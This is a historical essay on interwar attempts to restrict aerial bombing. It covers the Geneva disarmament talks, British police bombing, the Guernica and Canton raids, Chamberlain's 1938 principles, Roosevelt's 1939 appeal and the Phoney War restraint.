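The ban did have some effect. Germany had no substantial air force for more than a decade, and in 1933 its secret stock of combat aircraft was small. The Junkers 52 was also a mediocre bomber that the air force replaced as soon as it could. But Germany kept an aircraft industry with designers, factories and trained crews, which was harder to create quickly than the aircraft themselves. The Allies could have destroyed that industry only by stopping Germans from flying at all, which they were unwilling to do even to a defeated enemy.

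### The French plan for civil aviation

The general disarmament conference opened at Geneva in February 1932. France came to it with a proposal to address convertibility by taking the capable civil aircraft out of national control, rather than by making civil aircraft less capable.

The plan came from André Tardieu, the French war minister, and the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) gives the details. France argued that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. As long as this was true, every air force had to keep pace with its neighbours' airlines as well as their air forces, and no state could safely disarm.

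Under the scheme, bodies called International Air Transport Unions would own all transport aircraft above a certain weight, and states and private owners could keep only smaller ones. All the European countries would belong to one union, run by an assembly of member states, a council and a managing committee. The union would decide which routes to open and license international companies to fly them, with pilots drawn from the member countries in fair proportions. It would also share out orders for new aircraft among national factories. The League of Nations could requisition the whole fleet at any time, and the member states would promise never to seize any of it.

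France claimed that this would allow civil aviation to develop freely, which the rules imposed on Germany had not. But the memorandum left the weight limit blank, and France admitted that weight alone might not be a sufficient test and that engine power might have to count too. The airfields would remain national property, and the factories would stay where they were. On any night dozens of international airliners would be on German, French or Italian soil. If a war began, only a promise would prevent the local government from taking them, so this limit on possessing aircraft had some of the same weakness as a rule on how they could be used.

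Many delegates also doubted French motives. Tardieu's wider plan included an international force to act against aggressors, but Davies quotes a private note in which Louis Aubert, who helped design the plan, called such common action "unreal" except "as a tactic". Even so, later French governments kept returning to the control of civil aviation, and abolishing bombers in Europe would probably have required some version of it.

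### The resolution of 23 July 1932

On 22 June the American president, Herbert Hoover, proposed abolishing bombers, tanks and heavy mobile guns. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union supported him. France objected that Hoover's proposal offered it no security, and Britain opposed most of the plan. The conference wrote a compromise before adjourning for the summer. Its air section, quoted in Hansard (1934), declared that air attack against the civilian population "shall be absolutely prohibited". The parties would also agree "as between themselves" to abolish all bombing from the air, provided they could settle on measures to make the ban effective.

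Madariaga (1932), in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, divided those measures into four:

- a limit on the number of military aircraft
- a limit on their characteristics, such as size
- regulation of civil aircraft, with full publicity about them
- an international regime for civil aircraft that exceeded the agreed specifications

The abolition of bombing therefore depended on solving every problem that had defeated the experts at Washington. The conference approved the resolution by 41 votes to 2, with eight abstentions, according to the Waikato Times report *Disarmament* (1932). Germany and the Soviet Union voted against it. Germany wanted the conference to recognise its equality of rights, a complaint that went beyond aircraft, and its delegates left when this did not happen. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, recommended the resolution partly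 by arguing that it committed nobody to anything against their essential convictions.

Madariaga, a Spanish delegate, reviewed the work in October. The conference's technical bodies had not studied limiting the number of aircraft. They had examined the characteristics of aircraft thoroughly but had not agreed on which were offensive. A subcommittee had drafted rules for civil aviation but had not yet considered supervision or the international regime.

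He also thought the first part of the resolution, a prohibition on attacking civilians, would remain "purely theoretical" unless states either confined bombing to military objectives or abolished it. The jurists at The Hague had tried to confine it nine years earlier with a list of targets. The conference did not return to that list and was trying to abolish bombing instead.

### Baldwin's speech

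On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin closed a House of Commons debate on disarmament for the government. His office, Lord President of the Council, had few duties, but he also led the largest party in the coalition, as the history site Airminded points out. People remember his speech, *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932), for the sentence "The bomber will always get through". In the rest of it, he methodically rejected nearly everything the conference had discussed.

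Baldwin argued that to defend one large town against aircraft flying at 20,000 feet, an air force would have to search sectors of up to hundreds of cubic miles, often in cloud. He said the only defence was attack, which meant killing "more women and children more quickly than the enemy". He also doubted that the proposed remedies would work. If states agreed to build smaller aeroplanes, scientists would make smaller and more powerful bombs. If they prohibited only the bombing of civilians, air forces would still attack munitions areas, because no enemy could risk leaving them alone. If they prohibited all bombing, a country facing defeat would break its word. He reminded the House that Britain had condemned gas and the bombing of towns in the last war but had soon used both.

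This left the abolition of air forces, which Baldwin said he favoured if it was possible. But civil aviation would remain, and there, he said, "you have your potential bombers". He said nobody quite knew what international control meant, and he wanted the countries with air forces, together with Germany, to investigate it.

The possibility of converting airliners into bombers was a serious problem for Baldwin's last option, the complete abolition of air forces, because it matters more as disarmament goes further. Fifty converted airliners would make little difference if each side had a thousand bombers, but they would be the strongest air force in Europe if nobody had any bombers or fighters. The small cheating that the battleship treaty could tolerate would therefore have been most dangerous under abolition.

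Baldwin's own examples weaken the argument of his speech. He said that war breaks down all conventions, but near the end he mentioned three powerful inventions that had been proposed during the First World War and never used. He credited the conscience of the world for this. If conscience could restrain governments in those cases, his rule had exceptions, and he left the matter to the young men who would do the flying without explaining why bombing could not become another exception.

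### The British draft and the American objection

Four days later France offered a new plan, set out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932). It would have banned bombers from national air forces and transferred them to the League. A European Air Transport Union would have managed public air transport in Europe, and the League would have had air units more powerful than any state's, ready to act at once against a violator. These units would have addressed the risk that a government would seize its airliners, but the plan required states to trust the League with the only bombers in Europe.

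The British proposal for a joint examination of civil aviation soon met resistance. In February 1933 the American delegate Hugh Gibson told the conference that the peculiar geographical position of the United States made international control neither feasible nor desirable there, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Regulation of Aviation* (1933). Other countries outside Europe agreed. The US State Department's *List of Papers* shows that Canada's delegation drafted a joint statement in March and that Washington approved it within a week. Simon later told the Commons that on 3 April Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States had declared that international control of civil aviation outside Europe presented "insuperable difficulties" and was not acceptable (Hansard, 1934).

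The United States was in an awkward position because it wanted bombing abolished without exceptions but refused to accept international control of its own civil aviation, which most governments thought abolition required. It could fairly reply that its domestic airliners could not bomb Europe and that the French plan for a European union did not need American membership. International control was a more serious problem for Britain, whose airlines flew to India and Africa. When a member of Parliament asked whether the proposals would hold back imperial aviation, Baldwin assured him that international control must not hamper the fullest development of flying (Hansard, 1933).

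According to Simon, no government besides those four rejected international control outright. Nobody, however, had produced a practical scheme that the others would accept.

The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, tried to rescue the disarmament conference with a complete treaty, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933). Article 34 would have abolished bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Article 35 would have required a permanent commission to find a way to abolish military aircraft, a step that depended on effective supervision of civil aviation. If it failed, the commission would work out the minimum number of military aircraft each country needed.

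In the meantime the draft set temporary limits. Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could each have 500 military aeroplanes, Poland 200 and Belgium 150. No aircraft except troop carriers and flying boats could weigh more than three tons empty. States not listed in the draft's table, including Germany, would have to keep to what they had on 1 January 1933, which for Germany officially meant no military aircraft.

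The draft prohibited building civil aircraft for use in war or designing them to take military fittings. Each state would report its civil aircraft to the League, whose inspectors could examine them at any reasonable time. If an inspector found a violation, the League would notify the government concerned and rely on it to suspend the aircraft's licence. The test for civil aircraft was much weaker than the one the Allies had applied to Germany, because it covered fittings and intentions but not speed, range or lifting power. A fast, long-range mail aeroplane with no bomb racks would have passed inspection.

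The draft also let a state that was at war, or felt threatened, suspend most of the convention, including the limits on aircraft numbers, but not the ban on bombing. Once fighting began, a government could therefore build as many bombers as it liked, and only its promise not to use them would restrain it.

### Police bombing

The exception for "outlying regions" protected a practice that Britain had developed in the 1920s. In Iraq, the Royal Air Force used eight squadrons, with armoured cars and locally recruited troops, to do the work of a much larger and more expensive army garrison. When a tribe raided its neighbours, sheltered wanted men or refused to pay taxes, an official sent it a demand. If the tribe did not comply, aircraft usually dropped a warning and then bombed its villages and livestock. They returned at intervals to stop people from going home or working in their fields, and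 continued until the leaders gave in.

Britain used similar methods on the north-west frontier of India, though the army kept overall control there. In 1925 the RAF attacked the Mahsud people of Waziristan from the air for 54 days, with almost no help from ground troops, and lost two men before the Mahsuds accepted terms.

Such bombing depended on making a community's life unbearable until it obeyed, though its defenders called it humane because people had time to leave. Article 23 of the Hague draft had prohibited bombing a town to make it pay money, and bombing to collect taxes came close to that. Some British officers disliked the method. Lionel Charlton, a senior RAF staff officer in Iraq, gave up his post after he saw bombed villagers in a local hospital.

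The British government first raised the reservation at Geneva in guarded language. Its statement of 7 July 1932, in Hansard (1932), proposed to prohibit all bombing except within limits that a convention would later define as precisely as possible. It added that Britain relied on aircraft more than any other power to police undeveloped regions. *The Limitation of Air Warfare* (1932), in the London weekly *The Spectator*, called the policy ambiguous and noted that a government ready to go to "any length" would not go as far as abolishing bombers.

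The July resolution abolished bombing only between the parties, which left frontier tribes unprotected without saying so. MacDonald's draft dropped that phrase and had to state the exception openly, and delegates attacked it when the conference discussed it on 27 May 1933. The New Zealand Herald's *Aerial Bombing* (1933) reports that some asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy fruits of civilisation that people nearer the capital would have to do without. Wellington Koo of China, whose country had suffered Japanese raids, condemned all bombing. The American delegate Hugh Wilson argued that people were coming to see bombing as a crime and that any exception would weaken this feeling. Anthony Eden replied for Britain that bombing unruly tribes avoided the heavier casualties of sending troops, and that a warning was usually enough. He offered to name the regions concerned.

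Eden's offer would have reduced the area covered by the exception. The larger problem was that Britain would still have needed bombers, crews and bomb factories to bomb villages in Waziristan, and it could have flown the bombers elsewhere. A ban with this exception could therefore restrict only the use of bombers, not their possession. Warnings could not replace the aircraft, because a tribe had reason to heed them only if bombs would follow.

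Historians disagree about how much harm the reservation did. Davies summarises Dick Richardson's argument that most powers favoured abolishing both bombers and bombing, and that Britain's persistence over police bombing made it "the laughing stock of Geneva". Lord Londonderry, the air secretary during the talks, lent this view some support in 1935, when he told the House of Lords that amid the public outcry he had had great difficulty in preserving the bomber, even for use on the frontiers of the Middle East and India. A. C. Temperley, a British general who attended the conference, criticised his government's position but denied that it had wrecked the conference.

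The evidence favours Temperley for 1933. If Britain had withdrawn the exception that May, the conference would still have had no scheme for civil aviation, and Germany would still have been demanding equality with France. Other governments could also use the British position as an excuse. France had colonies of its own. In May 1934 Arthur Henderson, the conference's president, took a new proposal against bombing to Paris. It still allowed police bombing in places such as north-west India and Morocco, as Time reported, but the French foreign minister was not impressed.

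Richardson's case is stronger for the summer of 1932, before Hitler took power, when Hoover's plan had wide support and Britain helped to stop it. An early British promise to give up bombers might have put real pressure on France. But Britain also objected to Hoover's proposals on tanks and warships, so police bombing was only one reason for its opposition. The police-bombing reservation seems to have helped prevent a ban on possessing bombers from being properly tried, but not to have been the only obstacle.

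### Germany leaves the conference

Germany returned to the conference after Britain, France and the United States recognised, in December 1932, its claim to equal rights "in a system which would provide security for all nations". In the May 1933 debate its delegate, Rudolf Nadolny, said that Germany would do everything possible to prevent the military use of civil aeroplanes. That same month Hermann Göring's new air ministry was organising an air force, using the airline and the flying clubs as cover.

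France knew about some of the German violations, and in June it asked to test the system of supervision for four years before reducing its own arms. Davies thinks this was reasonable and that France conceded more than any other power, because it now accepted that Germany would eventually be its equal. Temperley thought the trial period doomed the talks because it treated Germany like a convict on probation. Britain and the United States accepted the French amendment in September. Germany left the conference on 14 October 1933 and the League soon afterwards.

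Both views of the trial period may be right. Germany was already evading one set of air clauses, so no French government could trust its promises and disarm. Hitler was unlikely to accept any agreement that stopped him from rearming at once, and he would probably have found a different grievance if the offer had been more generous.

In June 1934 the conference told its air committee to resume work on the July 1932 resolution, including the four conditions that nobody had met. A year later, after Göring had announced that Germany had an air force, a member of Parliament asked Eden whether Britain would press for new talks on abolishing military aviation and internationalising civil aviation. Eden replied that this would serve no useful purpose until all the principal powers could take part (Hansard, 1935).

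## Public pledges in place of a treaty: the 1938 principles and Roosevelt's 1939 appeal

By 1935 the talks at Geneva had stalled and the Hague code was still a draft. Governments turned to public declarations of what they thought the law was or what they intended to do. A government can issue a declaration quickly, without waiting for ratification, inspectors or an agreed definition of a bomber. Its officers can turn the declaration into orders, and neutral governments can complain if those commitments are broken. But a declaration of this kind restricts only how aircraft are used, not how many a state has. The declarations of 1938 and 1939 also left each government to interpret the wording for itself.

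### The bombing of towns in Spain and China

Civil war broke out in Spain in July 1936, when General Franco and other officers rebelled against the Republic. Germany and Italy lent Franco aircraft and crews, and on 26 April 1937 they bombed the small Basque town of Guernica. According to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Material destruction and death toll*, the raid completely destroyed 271 buildings, over 85 per cent of the total, but did not touch the weapons factories or the Errenteria bridge, the only strategic objectives there.

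Estimates of the dead differ widely. The Basque government registered 1,654 deaths, and the mayor counted another 450 in a single shelter. The Nevada account's minimum of 2,000 combines these two counts. North American Basque Organizations' *Bombing Gernika* puts the number at over 800. The Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *The Condor Legion and the "Other Guernicas"* cites recent research that puts it at about 300.

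Franco's government denied that anyone had bombed Gernika. Franco accused the Basque nationalists of burning it, and this remained the official Spanish version until 1975. The Volunteer's *The nature and rationale of the Gernika bombing* (2013), which summarises research in more than 12,000 documents, treats the denial as part of the regime's propaganda. Hermann Göring, questioned at Nuremberg, called the raid lamentable but said that Germany could not have carried out such experiments anywhere else at the time. Franco disputed the facts rather than the rule against bombing civilians, and any government could do the same, however firmly it had condemned such bombing.

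In March 1938 aircraft fighting for Franco bombed Barcelona for three days. The American ambassador in Rome, Phillips, raised the matter with the Italian foreign minister, Count Ciano. Ciano said that Barcelona was not an "open" city because it was a centre of government and held large stocks of arms and many troops. He also said that Italy had no authority over the Italian aircraft in Spain, which took their orders from Franco. He added that Italy had advised against continuing such attacks, which is hard to reconcile with these defences.

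That June, a member of Parliament named Henderson told the House of Commons that Barcelona had suffered more than 1,000 casualties in the three days. He said raids had killed 378 people at Alicante and caused 500 casualties at Granollers, a small town where the British Minister reported no military objectives. Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — III* (2011) quotes his figures.

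The heaviest losses he mentioned were in southern China. Japan had been at war with China since July 1937, and the League of Nations had passed a resolution that September about Japanese bombing of open Chinese towns. Between 28 May and 11 June 1938, Japanese aircraft bombed Canton twelve times, killing an estimated 3,000 civilians and wounding 5,500. A Japanese spokesman said the raids would continue to show the Chinese that resistance was futile. Phillips (1938), citing a Vatican newspaper, reported that the Japanese foreign minister responded to a Vatican appeal by promising to protect civilians by all means "permitted by military developments". That condition could have allowed commanders to bomb almost any target.

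### Chamberlain's three principles

The British government was reluctant to say which raids were unlawful. In May 1938 an MP asked whether forces had the right to bomb from so high that they were certain to hit many non-combatants. The minister R. A. Butler replied that attacks on non-combatants were illegal, but that whether a given action amounted to such an attack had to be determined in each case (Hansard, 1938), and he did not say by whom.

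The opposition forced a full debate on 21 June. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour member, argued that the Hague rules of 1923 were binding although no state had ratified them. He said the jurists who drafted them had merely applied existing law to aircraft, and that every international lawyer in the world agreed. He was exaggerating, because although the rule against deliberately bombing civilians was arguably older law, Article 24 had replaced the test of whether a town was undefended with a new one, and lawyers had been arguing about the new test ever since.

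Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, replied that there was no code of air warfare "which is the subject of general agreement". He thought, however, that three principles from the law of land and sea warfare also applied to aircraft (Hansard, 1938). It was unlawful to bomb civilians as such. Targets had to be legitimate military objectives that airmen could identify. Airmen also had to take reasonable care not to bomb nearby civilians when attacking those targets.

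Chamberlain spent much of the speech explaining how difficult these principles would be to apply. He asked whether a church became a military objective if an army used it as a divisional headquarters. A member called out that it depended which side it was on. Chamberlain rebuked him for partisanship, but the heckler had identified a real problem, since in war the two sides would decide such questions themselves. Chamberlain also pointed out that a bomb aimer flying at over 300 miles an hour had to release his bombs miles from the target. If they killed civilians, it would be very hard to tell whether he had aimed poorly or been careless. Chamberlain still believed that there had been deliberate attacks on civilians in both Spain and China.

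Noel-Baker wanted the government to act as well as condemn. Franco's aircraft were also attacking British merchant ships, and Noel-Baker proposed stopping trade with Franco's Spain, impounding his funds, or refusing to bring a new treaty with Italy into force until the attacks stopped. He read out reports from the *Times* correspondent in Rome that the Italian government would deplore any restriction on bombing, because it expected Franco's superiority in the air to shorten the war. Chamberlain rejected Noel-Baker's proposals as useless or too likely to draw Britain into the conflict. Stating principles carried no such risk, which probably made it attractive to a cautious government, but it gave Italy no reason to change its position.

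### The League resolution of 30 September 1938

The Spanish Republic put the protection of civilians on the agenda of the League Assembly that autumn. In *Memorandum on the Nineteenth Assembly of the League of Nations*, Cremins (1938), the Irish delegate at Geneva, thought definite results very doubtful but wanted the Assembly to try. According to the New Zealand delegate's report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, the Spanish representative, Azcárate, admitted that his government did not expect the League to do anything in time to help Spain. He repeated the government's promise not to take reprisals against civilians on Franco's side.

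Britain then offered Chamberlain's three principles as the basis for a resolution. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938) saw little more than "a melancholy academic interest" in them. The magazine argued that such an agreement had to be workable and that states had to trust one another to keep it. It doubted that any country would consider even one gas mask unnecessary, even if every nation ratified the principles.

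The Assembly adopted them on 30 September, the day Chamberlain flew home from Munich. In the text that the National Library of New Zealand holds, it recognised them as "a necessary basis for any subsequent regulations". The Assembly thus affirmed that bombing civilians was already illegal but left the detailed rules for later. The resolution differed from the 1923 draft in several ways:

| | 1923 draft | 1938 League principles |
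|---|---|---|
| Attacks on civilians | Article 22 forbids bombing in order to terrorise or injure them | Intentional bombing of civilian populations is illegal |
| Permitted targets | Listed objects whose destruction brings a distinct military advantage | Legitimate military objectives, undefined, which must be identifiable |
| Civilians near a target | Away from land fighting, aircraft must not attack if this means indiscriminate bombardment | Airmen must not bomb them through negligence |
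| Towns near land fighting | A looser rule applies | No separate rule |
| Compensation | The attacking state must pay for violations | None |

The principles were weaker on most points. Because they did not list legitimate objectives, a government could claim that a steel mill or a power station was one, the kind of argument Article 24 had been drafted to prevent. The third principle also made negligence the test for attacks near civilians. If a commander expected ninety-five bombs in a hundred to fall on the houses around a shell factory, the stricter reading of Article 24 required him to call off the attack. Under the League's wording, he could argue that his crews were not negligent, however many people they killed, because they had aimed as carefully as their equipment allowed.

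The 1938 text was stricter than Article 24 in one respect. The League's second principle required crews to be able to identify the target, which Article 24 did not expressly do. Crews therefore could not lawfully drop bombs through cloud on a district where they merely believed there was a factory. The principles also applied equally at the front and far behind it.

Britain had already sent officers to Spain to investigate bombed towns, and the Assembly also asked for their reports to go to the League. In January 1939, according to Papers Past's *League Resolutions*, the League Council concluded from this work that some air attacks had been directed against civilians "either intentionally or negligently". The third principle made negligent attacks unlawful too, so the investigators did not have to prove what the crews had intended.

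Some governments did not want such inquiries. Poland accepted the general principles, but its delegate refused to support any resolution that condemned a particular case, even indirectly. According to the report in the National Library of New Zealand, he and the Hungarian delegate said they would abstain on the recommendation. When the Council later asked governments for information about Japanese bombing in China, the United States declined. The British ambassador, Lindsay (1939), reported the State Department's view that its protests to Japan were already public and that repeating them would achieve nothing.

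The Americans had made more practical use of a declaration, to discourage aircraft exports. After the secretary of state condemned the bombing of civilians, his department wrote to every registered aircraft manufacturer and exporter. The letter, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, warned that the department would issue licences only "with great regret" for exports to countries that bombed civilians. In June 1939 Lindsay was told that exports to Japan of aircraft and bombs for bombing civilians had stopped entirely. If so, a non-binding statement had cut off some of Japan's supplies, because American companies needed their government's goodwill. It could do little to a country like Germany that built its own bombers.

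The detailed regulations never followed. In March 1939 a member of Parliament asked Butler when the League resolution would take effect. Butler answered that the whole question was "now under consideration" (Hansard, 1939).

### Roosevelt's appeal, clause by clause

Germany invaded Poland early on 1 September 1939. The same day, President Franklin Roosevelt sent an appeal to Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. He recalled the bombing of civilians in recent wars and warned that hundreds of thousands of people might now die in the same way.

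He addressed "every government which may be engaged in hostilities", but the telegram went only to those five. It did not go to Japan, which was still at war in China, or to the Soviet Union, which invaded Poland on 17 September.

Roosevelt asked each government "publicly to affirm its determination" that its forces would not carry out certain kinds of bombing. He was asking for separate statements of intention rather than an agreement, so the governments did not have to negotiate a common text and each could promise something slightly different.

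Roosevelt asked governments to renounce the bombing of "civilian populations or of unfortified cities", but he defined neither term. Bombing a civilian population could mean only aiming at civilians, or it could include hitting them while aiming at a railway yard. Article 25 of the land war regulations protected "undefended" places rather than "unfortified" ones, and it was unclear whether anti-aircraft guns made London or Berlin fortified cities. Taken literally, the appeal would also have protected an arsenal in an unfortified city, which the 1923 draft did not.

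Roosevelt asked the governments to pledge that they would "in no event, and under no circumstances" carry out such bombing, on the understanding that the same rules would be "scrupulously observed by all of their opponents". The promise therefore depended on reciprocity, despite its absolute wording. Roosevelt did not explain how anyone would establish a breach, or whether one stray raid would release the other side from the whole promise. He also did not say what would follow if a government bombed one opponent but spared that opponent's allies, a case that arose at once.

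### The replies

The British Embassy in Washington (1939) delivered its government's answer on 1 September. Britain had already decided to confine bombing to "strictly military objectives", and would do so on the understanding, proposed by Roosevelt, that its opponents would follow the same rules. Bullitt, the American ambassador in Paris, received the French reply at 6:15 that evening. France had ordered its commander-in-chief to spare civilians and attack only strictly military objectives. France would decide for itself whether the enemy had broken these restrictions, and reserved the right to respond with any action "which it might consider appropriate".

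Hitler's reply made German restraint conditional on the enemy's, although it seemed at first to go further. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, read it to the House of Lords later that month. In the translation in Hansard's *War and civilians German declarations* (1939), Hitler endorsed Roosevelt's request "unconditionally", but that request was for governments to make public declarations. He then wrote that his air force had orders to attack only military objectives, and that a "self-evident prerequisite" for keeping those orders in force was that opposing air forces did the same. His speech to the Reichstag that morning was more threatening. According to the French ambassador's report in ibiblio's *The Outbreak of Hostilities*, he said that an enemy who took German restraint as a licence to act as he pleased would receive a reply to "deprive him of hearing and sight".

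Italy gave no pledge. An official in Rome told Phillips that Italy would not start military operations, so the question did not arise. Poland replied to Roosevelt, but the Gisborne Herald's *Attitude to Roosevelt* (1939) carried a message from Warsaw in which the Polish government said that its civilian losses already made it doubtful that Germany would comply.

All three great powers that accepted Roosevelt's appeal had replaced his ban on bombing "unfortified cities" with a promise to attack only military objectives, so they could lawfully attack an arsenal in any city. None of them listed these objectives. On 3 September the British Government (1939) sent Washington a joint declaration with France that promised to attack only military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word". It again reserved freedom of action if the enemy did not observe the same restrictions.

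Hitler almost certainly sent his reply, with its assurance, on 1 September, the day his air force began bombing Poland. In December 1943 the minister George Hall told Parliament that Hitler had answered on 3 September, after the Germans had bombed Warsaw six times on the first day of the war (Hansard, 1943). But in the reply Hitler mentions "my Reichstag speech of to-day", and he gave that speech on the morning of 1 September. Newspapers in New York and London had the text of the reply by 2 September. In the American record, the chargé d'affaires in Berlin, Alexander Kirk, also refers back to a telegram he had sent on the subject late on 1 September.

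On 12 September the British ambassador, Lothian (1939), gave the State Department a copy of the secret orders to British commanders and asked that they receive no publicity. The British Government had turned the three principles of 1938 into instructions and added a list of targets, narrower than that of Article 24 because it left out factories. Commanders were not to bomb an anti-aircraft gun in the centre of a town, or a populated area that they knew contained a target they could not locate precisely. They also had to weigh the danger to civilians against the military importance of the target.

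These restrictions were to stay in force until further notice, "even in retaliation" for indiscriminate bombing by the enemy. Britain's private position was thus less conditional than its public one for the moment. It had good reason to hide this, because an enemy who knew about the orders would have had less to fear from breaking the rules. But the government described the orders as a policy that it might be "expedient to adopt at the outset of the war", and it could withdraw them whenever it liked.

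### Poland's complaint

Poland was the first test of the German pledge. In the Lords, Lord Strabolgi asked Halifax whether the pledge applied there, since Germany had not formally declared war on Poland. Halifax said he saw no such limit in the wording but knew no more about its meaning than anyone else in the House.

Biddle, the American ambassador to Poland, reported that on 3 September a German bomber dropped six heavy bombs near his villa outside Warsaw. He thought the attack was deliberate because the pilot had released the bombs at the bottom of a low dive. In a longer report that Gunther (1939), the American minister in Romania, forwarded on 16 September, Biddle described low-flying aircraft dropping incendiaries on the centre of Krzemieniec and machine-gunning its market place. In many cases he found it hard to explain the raids as anything but an attempt to terrorise civilians. Biddle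 was a neutral and had seen some of the attacks himself, so his evidence was better than either side's communiqués, though he too had to infer what the crews intended.

By then the Germans had openly changed their policy. In a communiqué that Kirk sent from Berlin, Hitler's headquarters said that Polish authorities were calling on the people of open towns to resist German troops. It claimed that German airmen had shown "excessive consideration" for such places on condition that the enemy did not turn them into war zones. It said that German forces would now break resistance there by every available means, and that the Polish government would bear full responsibility for what happened to the inhabitants.

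Hitler had set a different condition on 1 September. He had promised restraint as long as opposing air forces attacked only military objectives, but the communiqué complained about resistance on the ground and did not accuse Polish airmen of anything. The Germans did have an argument under older law, which allowed an army to bombard a defended town, and Roosevelt's phrase "unfortified cities" left room for it. That argument might cover parts of the siege of Warsaw, but it could not excuse earlier raids on undefended towns.

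The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1939) called the announcement Germany's delayed answer to Roosevelt. The magazine thought it had been obvious that Hitler could at any moment accuse the Poles, French or British of fighting by "other methods". Each government had promised to obey the rule only while its enemies did, and had kept the right to decide whether they had broken it. A government could honestly mistake a badly aimed raid for a deliberate one, or it could invent a breach or, like Germany, find a new condition. The British investigators in Spain had shown that outsiders could sometimes establish the facts, but the 1939 pledges provided for no such inquiry.

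The Polish president, Ignacy Mościcki, complained directly to Roosevelt that German aircraft had bombed open towns methodically and with premeditation, killing and wounding thousands of civilians (Papers Past, *Murder Bombing*). In *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, Roosevelt (1939) replied on 18 September that he was deeply shocked by this and by reports from his own officials. But he did not say that Germany had broken its word, and he threatened no consequences. He asked all "the Governments of the belligerent countries", rather than Germany alone, to renew their orders against bombing civilians.

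Two days later a British minister confirmed to Parliament that reliable sources supported Biddle's account. When Henderson asked whether the government was in touch with Roosevelt about the pledges, the minister told him to ask another department (Hansard 1939). The Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, had a grievance against the British. According to Biddle, Beck's reports from London indicated that they were now citing the possible effect on American opinion as a reason not to bomb German industry and communications. If those reports were accurate, concern for American opinion was restraining Britain more than the German pledge was restraining German aircraft over Poland.

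## Why Britain, France and Germany held back from September 1939 to May 1940

German aircraft bombed Polish towns in September 1939, but Britain, France and Germany did not bomb one another's cities for the first eight months of the war. They held back even though all three had told Roosevelt that their restraint depended on the enemy's.

### The orders to the three air forces

*La Drôle de Guerre*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force, describes the conditional programme that the British Cabinet approved on 1 September. If Germany began unrestricted air attacks, Bomber Command, the RAF's long-range bombing force, would attack oil plants and other vital objectives even if civilians suffered. If Germany kept to purely military targets, Bomber Command would attack the German fleet and drop leaflets on the German people. The Cabinet kept to this milder course despite the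 raids on Poland, and for more than six months British crews did not deliberately bomb anything on German soil.

Britain held back more than its secret instructions to commanders required, since these would have allowed an attack on an isolated German airfield. According to Webster and Frankland's official history of the bombing campaign, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (1961), military targets on land were so hard to define, and to hit without hitting anything else, that attacking warships seemed the most it was wise to try.

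RAF crews faced detailed restrictions even when attacking warships. They could not enter Danish or Dutch territorial waters, and they could not attack a warship escorting merchant vessels if they might damage the merchantmen. They also had to leave alone any warship in dock or berthed at a quay, because a bomb that missed might kill people ashore. The copy of the instructions that the British Embassy in Washington gave the Americans applies the same reasoning to a troop transport at a commercial wharf. The ship was unquestionably a military objective, but the risk to civilians might be out of all proportion to its importance. On 18 December the crews of twenty-two Wellington bombers flew over the Wilhelmshaven area in clear weather and saw many warships, but they dropped no bombs because all the ships were in dock or harbour. The RAF lost twelve aircraft on that flight.

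The leaflet flights caused the Cabinet almost as much trouble. On the first night of the war, ten Whitley bombers dropped about six million leaflets over Hamburg, Bremen and the Ruhr, according to *Royal Air Force in September 39*, published by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance. The Cabinet stopped the flights after a week, in response to criticism that Britain was dropping Chamberlain's speeches on Germany while Poland was under attack. It allowed them again before the end of September, provided that officials called them "special reconnaissance" in public. The flights stopped again after some crews strayed over Belgium and the Netherlands, and crews were then barred from the Ruhr for a time.

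France had few bombers of its own, and its generals wanted the British ones to attack troop columns, military communications and airfields once the German army moved. General Gamelin, the supreme commander, thought that the less bombing there was before then, the better his chances of victory in the spring.

Hitler ordered his forces in the West to stay on the defensive. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study of escalation for the American research organisation RAND, reports that they were to leave the first move to the Allies and scrupulously respect Dutch and Belgian neutrality. Prewar German plans had already reserved decisions about bombing cities for senior leaders. A 1937 plan required the war minister's consent for air attacks on targets of mainly political importance, such as Paris, and a 1938 plan for invading Czechoslovakia allowed only Hitler to authorise retaliatory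 raids on the population. On 23 September 1939 Hitler lifted several limits on the war at sea, including the ban on sinking enemy merchant ships without warning, but his bombers still did not attack British or French towns.

### Scapa Flow and Sylt

These orders still allowed both sides to attack warships. On 4 September one of the first British bombers to attack the German fleet crashed onto the cruiser *Emden* and killed some of its crew. In October German aircraft attacked warships in the Firth of Forth, killing 16 men and wounding 44, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. The next day about four aircraft raided the naval anchorage at Scapa Flow in Orkney, ministers told the Lords (Hansard, 1939). Neither government treated such attacks as breaches of the pledges, since a warship was a military objective under any definition.

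The raid on Scapa Flow on 16 March 1940 was more dangerous because it killed a civilian. About fifteen German bombers came in at dusk. A local history quoted in Long's *When the bombs fell* gives their targets as the fleet and the naval airfield at Hatston. The bombers damaged the cruiser *Norfolk* and killed four men aboard, according to TracesOfWar's *Bombardment of air base Hörnum, 19-20 March 1940*, though Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 196536* lists six dead sailors. Bombs also fell on the hamlet of Bridge of Waithe, killing James Isbister, aged 27, and wounding seven others. The Orcadian's *When the bombs fell on Stenness* mentions a theory that the crews had mistaken a civil airfield there for a military one.

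British ministers belittled the raid when they could have announced that Germany had broken its word. Chamberlain, quoted in the newspaper report *Scapa Flow Raid*, called it a "very unimportant affair", although by his own figures the Germans had scattered 121 high-explosive and 500 incendiary bombs over a hundred square miles. Winston Churchill, then navy minister, told the Commons that it was "petty and ill-directed" (Hansard, 1940).

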